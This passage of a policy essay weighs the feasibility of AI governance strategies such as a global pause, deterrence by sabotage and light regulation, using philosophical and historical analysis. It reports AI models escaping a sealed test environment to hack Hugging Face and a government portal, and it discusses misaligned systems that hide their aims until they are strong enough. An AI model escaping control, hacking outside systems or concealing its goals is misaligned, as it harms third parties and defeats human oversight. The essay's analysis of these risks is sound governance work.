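Barnett and Scher think visibility and the potential for sabotage are probably high today, because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips. They worry that this could change if a country put its data centres underground, spread a training run over many sites, or made an algorithmic breakthrough.

Some simple algebra shows how much depends on the odds. Let G be what a country gains if its project succeeds, L what it loses if a rival sabotages the project, and q the chance of successful sabotage. If holding back is worth zero, the threat deters only when:

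qL > (1 − q)G

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the rival notices in time, a 70% chance that it then decides to attack, and a 70% chance that the attack works. That makes q about 34%, so L has to be nearly twice G. If q is 90%, L only has to exceed a ninth of G. In a nuclear war L includes a country's cities, but here it might be only a data centre, which a rich country can rebuild, while G is permanent superiority over everyone else. Deterrence therefore needs either a much better chance of success than 34% or threats against something more valuable than the data centre, which would bring back the danger of war.

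Another objection is that AI progress has no obvious moment to strike. Supporters can answer that governments could agree on one, such as when AI does nearly all of a project's research. But METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, and a foreign intelligence service would have to judge this with less evidence than they had.

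A government might also retaliate against the wrong culprit, which could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent. After the incidents of 2026, a government whose data centre was attacked couldn't be certain that a rival government was responsible, because a runaway swarm of agents might have done it.

Supporters can also reply that deterrence doesn't require perfect visibility, since large projects employ many people who might talk, and a government that only fears sabotage may still proceed more cautiously. They can add that rivals will consider sabotage whether or not anyone calls it a strategy, so it is better to have rules for it. That is a good argument for hotlines and remote data centres, but it doesn't show that mutual threats could keep the peace for decades.

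Deterrence and a national lead can't both work against the same rival. Deterrence works only if the rival is able and willing to stop the project, and a lead is useful only if it isn't. A government that plans to win the race while using threats to keep China from winning has to explain why China's threats won't stop its own project.

### Light regulation and the bills in Congress

The September accord at the White House left the companies largely in charge of their own safety. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility, while Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". Self-policing depends on executives listening to internal safety warnings, but The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking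 outside systems.

Members of Congress have proposed stricter rules. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Distinctive terms | What it could stop |
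|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Particular models that the government judges dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before release of an advanced model | Unsafe releases |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Dangerous development before release, and some racing |

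Approval before release would come too late to prevent the failure that alarmed Amodei, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was still testing them. A company could also keep a dangerous model for its own research and never apply to release it. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with this because its evaluators would work inside the companies. Its power to limit the growth of capabilities would also turn light regulation into a legally enforced slowdown.

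But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it on the first day of 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic's AI leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such extrapolations can easily be wrong by a year or more. If this one is about right, the measures would start after the period when they were most needed.

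Passing any of the three is uncertain, since Trump has rejected regulation and, as Huamani notes, most Republicans have sided with him. None would bind a developer in China. They would still do more than the accord, and they could put in place the inspectors and legal powers that a slowdown or a pause would need later.

Without such laws, light regulation depends on companies' own caution and outside defences being enough. One version, defensive acceleration, invests heavily in technologies that protect people from dangerous uses of AI. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about it because they think some technologies, notably biological weapons, are much easier to attack with than to defend against. They also expect companies to release highly capable models openly, after which no regulator could recall them.

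### The six strategies compared

The ratings below are judgments as of December 2026. Accessibility means the chance of putting a strategy in place by the end of 2028, and stability means the chance that it then lasts ten years. Neither rating covers whether the strategy would prevent a catastrophe, which depends on the assumption in the last column. "For now" marks a hard constraint that better methods might remove.

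| Strategy | Key agent | Hard constraints | Main soft constraints | Accessibility | Stability | Assumption on which it rests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global pause | US and Chinese governments together | For now, no reliable way to detect small research projects | Neither government wants one; investors' losses; fear of cheating | Low | Medium for a few years, low for decades | Governments come to fear losing control more than losing the race |
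| Aligned sovereign | A leading developer, or governments acting jointly | For now, no method for reliably giving a superintelligence good goals | Public hostility; governments' refusal to give up power | Very low | High, even if its goals are wrong | Someone gets the goals right before launch |
| Coordinated slowdown | Leading AI companies and the US government | For now, no precise measure of the rate of progress | Antitrust law; companies that refuse; distrust of China | Medium in the US, low worldwide | Low to medium | A year or two of extra research makes a large difference |
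| National lead | US government | For now, the same lack of an alignment method | Espionage; cost; rivals' resistance | Medium | Low | The leader stops in time and rivals let it win |
| Deterrence by sabotage | US and Chinese governments separately | Nobody can deter a project by threatening it if they can't find it | Doubtful threats; unclear triggers; risk of escalation | Medium to high | Low to medium | Projects stay visible and easy to damage |
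| Light regulation | US companies, with Congress and the states | None | Competition; weak enforcement; pressure for stronger rules after incidents | Already in place | Low | Alignment is fairly easy, or companies are careful enough without compulsion |

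## How feasibility changes over time

A judgment of feasibility can be right when somebody makes it and wrong two years later. If a global pause has poor prospects for anyone who starts work on it in December 2026, someone who starts in 2028 could face better odds or much worse ones, depending partly on what people do in the meantime.

### Learning Portuguese

Silva distinguishes synchronic feasibility, which covers what an agent can do at a particular moment, from diachronic or dynamic feasibility, which also covers what the agent could become able to do. Silva illustrates this with Lawford-Smith's example of a person who can't speak Portuguese today but may be fluent after a few years of lessons. The odds of success can change too, so a reform that would probably fail this year may have a good chance after a decade of campaigning.

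Governments that wanted to monitor AI chips would be in much the same position as the student learning Portuguese. Their inspectors can't yet count the operations a chip performs, but engineers could probably develop the hardware to do this within a few years. However, AI companies keep advancing while governments learn to monitor them, whereas Portuguese stays the same while she studies it.

### Principles, institutions and transitions

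When critics call an ambitious goal unrealistic, Gilabert wants to know which part of it they mean. He distinguishes three levels:

- principles, which set out what is worth achieving
- institutions, which put the principles into practice
- transitions, which lead from the present situation to those institutions

A failure at one level need not discredit the level above. Gilabert rejects the common view that the failure of central planning refuted socialism, because planning was only one way of pursuing equality, freedom and solidarity. Another is market socialism, in which every citizen starts with equal coupons for buying shares in companies. Citizens may spend the dividends but can't sell the coupons for cash, and the coupons return to a common pool when they die. Gilabert calls the ability to think of such alternatives "political imagination".

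For a global pause, the principle might be that nobody should build a superintelligence before people know how to make it safe. MIRI's draft treaty describes one set of institutions for implementing this. If its cap on training proved unenforceable, supporters could look for another design, such as a single international project or a limit on how many advanced chips anyone may make. But Gilabert accepts that a principle meant to guide action succeeds only if some way of implementing it works, so after enough failures it is up to supporters to produce a workable design.

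His best-known idea is the dynamic duty, a duty to change circumstances so that something good becomes achievable or easier to achieve. An ordinary duty is to bring about something good in present circumstances. For example, workers who couldn't vote campaigned for the vote, then used it to win minimum pay and shorter hours. Barnett and Scher propose a dynamic duty when they ask governments to build an Off Switch now and argue later about whether to use it.

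Sometimes a dynamic duty means passing up the best option available now. Gilabert imagines a party leader, Celeste, who can join an alliance dominated by a less progressive party and win modest reforms at the next election, or refuse, lose that election and build up her own party for a chance at much deeper reforms later. If the modest reforms have a value of 50, the years in opposition 30 and the deep reforms 100 (invented numbers), refusing has an expected value of 30 + 70*p*, where *p* is her chance of getting the deep reforms. Refusing is then better if *p* is above about 29%.

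Gilabert warns that an intermediate step can also become permanent, violate people's rights or lead to catastrophe. If refusing also carried a 10% chance of a catastrophe with a value of −300, Celeste would need about a 76% chance of winning the deep reforms. A national AI project that its supporters defend as a route to a negotiated halt is one of these dangerous steps. A chip registry is much safer. It would do little good by itself, but a pause would need one.

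Dynamic duties can also require agents to make themselves less powerful. Gilabert suggests that eliminating nuclear arsenals may be an example. Similarly, governments that wanted a pause to last might have to dismantle some of the chip factories that would let them end it quickly.

### Is dynamic feasibility incoherent or unknowable?

Wiens objects that the idea is confused. If a series of steps would lead to an outcome, the outcome is already feasible by a long and complicated route, and it was never infeasible. Gilabert thinks the disagreement is only about words. We can say that the student will gain the ability to speak Portuguese, or that she is already able to speak it later by studying first, and both descriptions fit the same facts.

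Silva thinks feasibility itself can change, and gives the example of same-sex marriage in the United States. Surveys found 12.6% of Americans in favour in 1988 and 54.9% in 2014, and the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in 2015. Many people changed their minds, but younger and more tolerant generations also replaced older ones. Silva concludes that legalisation had low feasibility in the 1980s and became highly feasible later, rather than being highly feasible all along by some complicated route.

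Specifying a start date and a deadline in the claim removes most of this dispute. A campaigner starting in 1988 had almost no chance of achieving legalisation by 1990, but a better chance of achieving it by 2015. But Silva is right that circumstances can improve without anyone trying to improve them, as they did when one generation replaced another. An accident could likewise make a pause more feasible.

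The other objection is that nobody can see far enough ahead to judge long-term goals. David Miller, a political philosopher, and Wiens both doubt that we can, partly because later generations may not take the remaining steps. Silva replies with "sunrise" laws, which legislators pass now but which take effect many years later, when the people who would have resisted them care less. He imagines an amendment to the US Constitution, effective in 50 years, that bans advertising for meat. Because amendments are very hard to repeal, its supporters could expect it to work without predicting the next 50 years in any detail. They would have less reason for confidence in Britain, where a simple majority in the House of Commons can change any law. Silva concedes that he can't judge the feasibility of anything 500 years away.

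Generations take decades to replace each other, which won't help if superintelligence is only a few years away. A law that takes effect at a certain level of AI capability might suit AI better than one that takes effect on a certain date. For example, legislators could agree now to halt training if AI systems started doing most of a company's research. Companies that think this is far off would have less reason to fight such a law, but they would have plenty of reason to dispute later whether their systems had reached the threshold.

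### The argument over a pause, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No leading company stopped. In some ways a pause would have been easier then than now, because fewer companies could train such systems and investors had much less money at stake. But few politicians saw any danger, and no government had an institute for testing advanced AI.

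Amodei wrote in September 2026 that pausing or slowing had made "little sense" in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models in 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so he compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models an almost endless source of insight, which makes an extra year or two valuable. His argument is mainly about the value of a pause rather than its feasibility, since governments might have been able to arrange a pause in 2023 even if it would have been useless.

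So his change of mind is not direct evidence that stopping AI has become easier, and he still calls a halt infeasible. But it does affect feasibility indirectly, because one person's judgment of value can alter what is feasible for somebody else. The attitudes of company leaders are a soft constraint on a president considering limits on AI, and a chief executive who sees value in more time will resist them less.

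Amodei identified a different obstacle in a 2024 interview, which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne quote in *AI Survival Stories*. He observed that governments got industries to do unprofitable things in the world wars because everyone could see the emergency. With AI, he said, "we don't have an emergency. We just have a line on a graph". This implies that evidence of a specific danger could make strategies feasible that would be impossible without it.

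The proposal itself had changed by October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's new statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The prohibition was narrower than the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, because companies could keep improving many of their products, but more demanding in that it had no set end date. Someone could therefore consistently judge either one feasible and the other infeasible.

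| Date | Event | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter asks for a six-month pause | Public awareness, but not anyone's means of stopping AI |
| October 2025 | Statement calls for a ban on superintelligence | The outcome under discussion |
| November 2025 | MIRI researchers publish a draft treaty | Means, since negotiators now have a text to work from |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's models hack another company | Information about the danger, and then attitudes |
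| September 2026 | Amodei proposes a slowdown | The value he sees in extra time, and so a soft constraint on governments |
| November 2026 | METR estimates that AI is advancing about twice as fast as before | Information about how quickly a constraint is tightening |

### Constraints that loosen and constraints that tighten

Several obstacles to a pause shrank over this period. Most Americans now think AI is developing too fast, researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors could monitor chips, and American and Chinese officials have a forum for discussing AI.

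Other obstacles grew, including the amount of money invested in AI. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) put reported private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion and expected China's total to grow by 48% in 2025, to $98 billion. Investors stand to lose from a halt. Cappelen and colleagues add that people come to depend on AI as they build it into their work, private lives and the economy, and may pass "points of no return" after which resisting further development becomes ever harder.

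Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another growing obstacle to a pause. Many observers place them three to six months behind the leading closed models (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). Because nobody can recall these models, a pause that began tomorrow would leave the public with roughly what the leading companies had three to six months ago. If it began in two years, the public would keep much more capable models, and inspectors would have to deal with whatever people could do with them.

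AI's growing role in AI research also reduces the time available. Jurkovic expects a dramatic speed-up in 2027, years before the best monitoring hardware could be in wide use.

Most of the favourable changes can also reverse. Public concern may fade, a new president may end the talks with China, and a chief executive may change his mind again. But releasing an open-weight model or publishing a better training method cannot be undone. This is a reason to act early, even for someone who expects political support for a pause to keep growing.

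### Is there a window?

A government that acts early will struggle to persuade others that the danger is real, and one that acts late may be unable to stop anything. The best time for a pause would be somewhere in between, if such a time exists. With invented figures, multiplying the chance that governments agree to try by the chance that the attempt works gives:

| Year | Governments agree to try | Attempt works | Chance of a pause | Attempt works, with preparation from 2026 | Chance of a pause |
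|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 80% | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 4% | 60% | 2.4% | 60% | 2.4% |
| 2027 | 20% | 40% | 8% | 50% | 10% |
| 2029 | 50% | 10% | 5% | 30% | 15% |
| 2031 | 70% | 2% | 1.4% | 15% | 10.5% |

Without preparation, the best year in this example is 2027. Preparation, such as registering chips and training inspectors, raises the best chance from 8% to 15% and moves it to 2029, when more governments are willing. It helps only slightly in 2027, so a government that judged the preparation by its immediate results might well cancel it.

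There may be no window at all. If governments stayed at 1% until the chance of success had fallen to 2%, there would never be a good time. That could happen if dangerous systems behaved well until they were too powerful to stop.

Muhammad Amir, a researcher in international relations, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* that the world may already have lost the power to stop AI's advance. He notes that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei within a year of Washington restricting China's access to advanced chips. He prefers rules that benefit each country whatever its rivals do, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force.

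Amir's evidence is weaker than it looks. The chip restrictions were imposed against China, so they show how it responds to pressure but not how it would behave under a treaty it chose to sign. Amir also mentions that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and that the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. To Amir this shows the limits of a halt in one place, because Anthropic noted that people could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability in rival systems. But it also shows that a government can make a leading developer switch off its best models. A pause would require the US and Chinese governments to do this to every developer in their own countries.

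### Using accidents to win a ban

A warning event is an AI incident serious enough to change what governments or the public will support. It might persuade governments to act while AI can still be stopped. Cappelen and colleagues consider three ways humanity could come to ban dangerous AI research. People might reflect carefully and decide against it, AI systems might persuade them, or accidents might frighten them. An accident could convince governments that the danger is real and give them something obvious to agree on, such as a ban on the particular capability that caused the harm.

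They think three features make an accident more likely to lead to a ban:

- It does a lot of damage, though not so much that few people survive to agree on anything.
- An AI system clearly caused it.
- Developers couldn't easily have prevented it with a small change to the system.

Bigger AI accidents increase support for radical strategies more, but they are less likely. In most years, there may be no accident large enough to affect support but small enough to recover from.

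Past disasters give some reason to think that an AI disaster could make a pause more feasible. The Hindenburg disaster of 1937 ended the development of passenger airships, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which injured nobody, did much to discourage the building of nuclear plants in the United States. But air pollution kills roughly seven million people a year and cars kill more than a million, and governments still allow cars and most sources of pollution. Airships were also fairly easy to give up, because travellers could soon cross the Atlantic by aeroplane instead. Governments that stopped AI would have no equally good substitute to offer.

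Cappelen and colleagues argue that safety research can make a catastrophe more likely by preventing smaller accidents. In a scenario they set in 2030, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Nobody is alarmed, development continues, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the old safeguards and destroys humanity. If the first AI had destroyed the city, people might have banned AI research in time. They therefore want to shift some effort from preventing accidents to "accident leveraging", which means working to make sure that an accident leads to a ban.

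### Unemployment as the warning

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, the University of Oslo philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred agree that a ban may need a shock but doubt that accidents will provide the right one. People who profit from AI can present a small accident as a technical glitch, while a huge one may come too late. There may also be no accident before the final one if a misaligned system hides its aims until it is strong enough to win.

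Sterri and Skjelbred propose using unemployment to make a worldwide ban on frontier AI research more feasible. If AI replaced workers quickly, unions, small businesses and the newly unemployed might together demand one. Mass job losses are hard to dismiss as a glitch, and people who have never thought about misaligned AI understand them immediately. The losses would need to come quickly, because workers who lose their jobs one at a time may blame themselves for not retraining. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that campaigners might, for a while, support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

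They acknowledge that this could go badly wrong. Unemployed specialists might misuse AI, voters might turn to authoritarian leaders, and tension between countries might rise, making any agreement harder to reach. The campaign would also need some people to speed up automation while others organised its victims, and the campaign would collapse if the victims found out.

In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise three further doubts. They know of no good example of workers' protests leading to a permanent ban on automation in an industry, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. The Luddites, who opposed textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, failed. Angry workers in one country, such as the United States, also have little influence over policy in another, such as China. And the faster businesses adopt AI, the harder it becomes for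 them to give it up.

Sterri and Skjelbred expect job losses to come before the greatest danger because investors want products that sell. But a company that kept its best models for its own research could reach dangerous capabilities while most people still had their jobs.

### What crises have changed before

Gilabert expects people to be more open to deep political change in a crisis, because the existing order is failing them. Wilkinson and colleagues make a similar case about AI. They thought in March 2026 that the rivalry between the United States and China made binding coordination close to impossible, and that a crisis might create a brief opening for it. Four things determine how much a crisis achieves:

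- **Framing.** People have to see it as a shared danger, not an isolated failure.
- **Authority.** Somebody whom others accept as legitimate has to be able to act quickly.
- **Pathways.** Laws, forums or emergency procedures have to exist already, because crises rarely create them from nothing.
- **Incentives.** Enough powerful groups have to benefit from keeping the reforms.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 met these conditions fairly well. Central banks and finance ministries already had the powers to intervene, and governments could negotiate through the G20. Those governments turned the existing Financial Stability Forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board, and new rules on bank capital followed. Poorer countries, which had also suffered, had little influence over these decisions.

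The opening a crisis creates doesn't last, because attention shifts and the old interests regroup. Chatham House therefore recommends preparing treaties in advance. Diplomats could draft the text now and leave enforcement, costs and limits on sovereignty for governments to settle when they approve it. Back-channels between rival governments and agreed procedures for shutting down a model would also help. These are dynamic duties in Gilabert's sense, and most are useful even if no crisis comes.

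The precedents make regulation after a crisis look more likely than a pause. After Chernobyl, governments made agreements on nuclear safety and accident warnings but kept their reactors running. After the 2008 financial crisis, banks had to hold more capital but kept lending. An AI crisis might likewise produce inspections and emergency procedures while development continued.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

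On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that models it was testing for hacking skill had broken out of their sealed environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers considered this the first real case of AI escaping human control, and that many called it a "warning shot". OpenAI's staff hadn't noticed for several days. Hugging Face had already gone to the police without knowing who the attacker was.

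The incident met some of the conditions for a warning event and failed others:

| Condition | How the incident measured up |
|---|---|
| Large damage | No. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal |
| AI clearly the cause | Yes |
| Hard to fix with a small change | Disputed |
| Framed as a shared danger | Partly |
| A legitimate authority able to act quickly | Weak. Most of the early decisions were the companies' own |
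| Existing pathways | Few, and none for limiting AI development internationally |
| Aligned incentives | No |

Ortutay (2026) reports in *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* that critics of the industry blamed many of the year's incidents on poor security at the companies. If they are right, the remedy is better security, and a pause looks excessive. But Amodei thinks it would be a mistake to treat the incident as one company's failure, since milder versions happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

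Companies that feared new rules also organised quickly. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, many of them, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google added their names later, but Anthropic did not sign. The following Monday, Nvidia and dozens of AI companies announced an alliance to build open-source tools for defence against hackers, using the threat of hacking to argue for spreading AI rather than restricting it.

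Still, the incident prompted OpenAI's slowdown in August, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), and helped persuade Amodei to propose a wider slowdown. In September, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal in June, and OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers were worried about safety.

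But no government agreed to a binding limit on AI development. This fits the view of Cappelen and colleagues that a small accident is unlikely to bring about a ban, although we can't infer from one case how large an accident would have to be. Having a text ready also seems not to be enough, since MIRI's draft treaty had been public for eight months and no government had started negotiating over it.

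### The moral objection to counting on harm

Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely in order to win support for a ban that may never come or may turn out to be unnecessary. The people who would die in such an accident have not agreed to it. They admit that their own proposal faces the same objection, but consider it less serious there because most people think it is acceptable for firms to replace workers with machines. But a firm that replaces workers is usually trying to cut costs, while campaigners following this proposal would want the workers to suffer enough to revolt.

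Cappelen and colleagues reply that leveraging an accident doesn't mean causing it, or allowing it in any morally important sense. They only want more effort to go into turning accidents into policy. This is a good defence of drafting a treaty in advance, which harms nobody. But their original paper also suggests that believers in leveraging may have reason to prefer making companies pay for accidents afterwards over licensing models beforehand, partly because this prevents fewer accidents. The reply is a poor defence of choosing a policy for that reason, since doing so means counting on people getting hurt.

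Sterri and Skjelbred also raise a practical objection, which is that campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would have little credibility when they demanded a ban because of it. Governments can avoid this problem by preparing for accidents while doing their best to prevent them. Miotti (2026) goes further in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, arguing that they should prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Nobody would have to be hurt first, but he would have to persuade the US and Chinese governments with the evidence they already have.

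## How reliable feasibility judgments are

No group of governments has ever tried to stop AI development worldwide, so anyone who calls a global pause feasible or infeasible is extrapolating. They usually rely on history, a forecast, or what the people involved say about their own options, and each of these has misled people before.

### Earlier attempts to restrain a technology

Scher (2025) went through the usual precedents in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about MIRI's treaty that he gave while still helping to draft it. He asked his audience to conclude only that regulating AI shouldn't be a "total non-starter", since governments have done similar things before, though that doesn't make it easy.

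The closest precedent for a global pause is probably the American proposal in 1946 to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their lead until then, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

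Less ambitious agreements worked better than people feared. In March 1963 President Kennedy said there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were four then, and there are nine today. That summer the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from abroad. They couldn't agree on inspections for underground tests, so those stayed legal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered countries without nuclear weapons help with nuclear power if they promised not to acquire the weapons.

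**Biological weapons.** The 1972 convention banned these weapons without providing for inspections. Western governments thought inspections would be impractical and that the weapons added little for a country with nuclear ones. They were right that countries would sign a ban, but the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. An anthrax leak in 1979 killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Outsiders learned the programme's scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989.

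**CFCs.** Manufacturers of CFCs, which destroy ozone, argued for years that they had no adequate substitutes. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries only to halve their use. Once companies knew the law would create a market for substitutes, they developed them quickly. By 1992, governments had agreed to end production in rich countries by 1996. When emissions of one CFC rose again in the 2010s, scientists detected the rise from air measurements and traced much of it to eastern China. The emissions then fell.

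**Recombinant DNA.** In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off certain gene-splicing experiments. They couldn't enforce this and relied on goodwill. As far as anyone knows, biologists complied for about seven months, then resumed work after a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules.

**Human cloning.** After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many commentators expected a cloned baby within a few years, even if cloning one were illegal. Nobody has produced credible evidence of one. Dozens of countries ban human cloning, although the United Nations has adopted only a non-binding declaration on it.

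Contemporaries made mistakes in both directions. They were too pessimistic about nuclear proliferation, CFCs and cloning, and too trusting about biological weapons.

| Case | Could outsiders check? | Profit at stake | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests and proliferation | Well above ground, partly below it | Low for weapons | Very high |
| Biological weapons | Barely | Low | Disputed |
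| CFCs | Yes, by sampling the air | Moderate | Low |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Barely | Low at the time | Low at the time |
| Human cloning | Only partly | Low | None |
| Advanced AI | Large training runs, yes; research, barely | Very high | Very high |

AI combines the features that made restraint hardest in the other cases. Scher adds that governments own nuclear weapons whereas private companies develop AI, and that the same improvements make AI both more useful and more dangerous. He puts the CFC market at about $10 billion and Nvidia's stock at $4 trillion in August 2025. That comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets sales against the total value of a company's stock. His rough guess is that the AI industry is about 30 times larger than the CFC industry.

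Unlike a nuclear weapon, which gives its owner an advantage, a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner along with everyone else. This difference favours a pause, but it matters only to governments that believe it, and Scher concedes that people don't yet see AI as dangerous in the way they see nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Restricting research has precedents too. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. So a democracy may fail to suppress an idea even when it claims the legal power to do so.

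The share of these attempts that succeeded shouldn't be treated as a probability, because writers choose their cases. Supporters of a pause tend to pick successes such as the ozone layer, while sceptics pick failures such as the Soviet anthrax. Cloning may belong on the list only because few people wanted a clone. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies despite a broad scientific consensus against it, and using that case instead of cloning would make biologists look much less restrained. A fair sample would start with every technology that somebody seriously proposed to restrain, but most of the proposals that went nowhere have been forgotten.

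### The record of forecasters

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this made Tetlock wonder what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Events the experts had called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and events they had called certain failed to happen about a quarter of the time.

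This is a good reason to distrust claims that something is politically impossible, but it doesn't mean a global pause has a 15% chance of happening. Many of Tetlock's questions asked whether something would rise, fall or stay about the same, and few concerned anything as drastic as stopping an industry's research worldwide.

Tetlock later identified superforecasters, people who forecast much better than most experts, but their record comes mainly from questions that resolved within about a year. They have done worse on AI. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, though AI experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but you would have forecast well by assuming that what they promised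 in six months would take six to 18 months.

Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September that year. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

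Other reviews found the forecasters more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%, though forecasters underestimated the score on a hacking benchmark by 20 percentage points. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared an older survey of 352 AI scientists with events six years later and judged their overall expectations "just right". But Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, concluded that the language models of 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts.

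These results suggest that people can forecast AI reasonably well a year ahead, and that most of their recent large errors have been underestimates of progress. Anyone planning a treaty should therefore allow for having less time than the forecasts imply. Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had much. This makes it less likely that job losses will arrive early enough to build support for a ban, as Sterri and Skjelbred hope.

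Forecasting a pause requires skill at both politics and AI. The people with the best record of forecasting geopolitics were among the worst at predicting AI progress. The company leaders who predicted AI progress best have no comparable record on geopolitics.

### Odds on a treaty

Several websites let people forecast or bet on AI agreements. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* covers whether the United States and China will sign such a treaty, and *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers whether they will be party to one. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* gives slightly later odds for the second question. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* comes closest to covering a global pause. It requires binding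 limits on frontier systems and credible enforcement.

| Event | Date of the odds | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| US and China sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | January 2025 | 35% before 2030, 59% before 2035, 71% before 2040 |
| US and China are party to such a treaty | July 2025 | 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040 |
| The same | August 2025 | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 |
| Enforced international moratorium on frontier AI | March 2026 | 23% by the end of 2033 |

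The odds for signing before 2030 are nearly twice those for being party by 2030. Part of the gap may be real, because a country can sign a treaty without becoming party to it. The United States signed a comprehensive nuclear test ban in 1996, but the Senate refused to ratify it. But about 20 people answered each question, at different times, so much of the gap may be noise.

The moratorium odds are also hard to reconcile with the other odds. A treaty that only monitors AI should be far easier to get than an enforced halt, yet the two have similar odds over similar periods. Manifold's market would count a halt imposed by a coercive coalition without China, which might explain some of this, but the small number of bettors probably explains more. All these odds date from before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and before Trump and Xi set up their dialogue, so they are a poor guide to the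 situation in December 2026.

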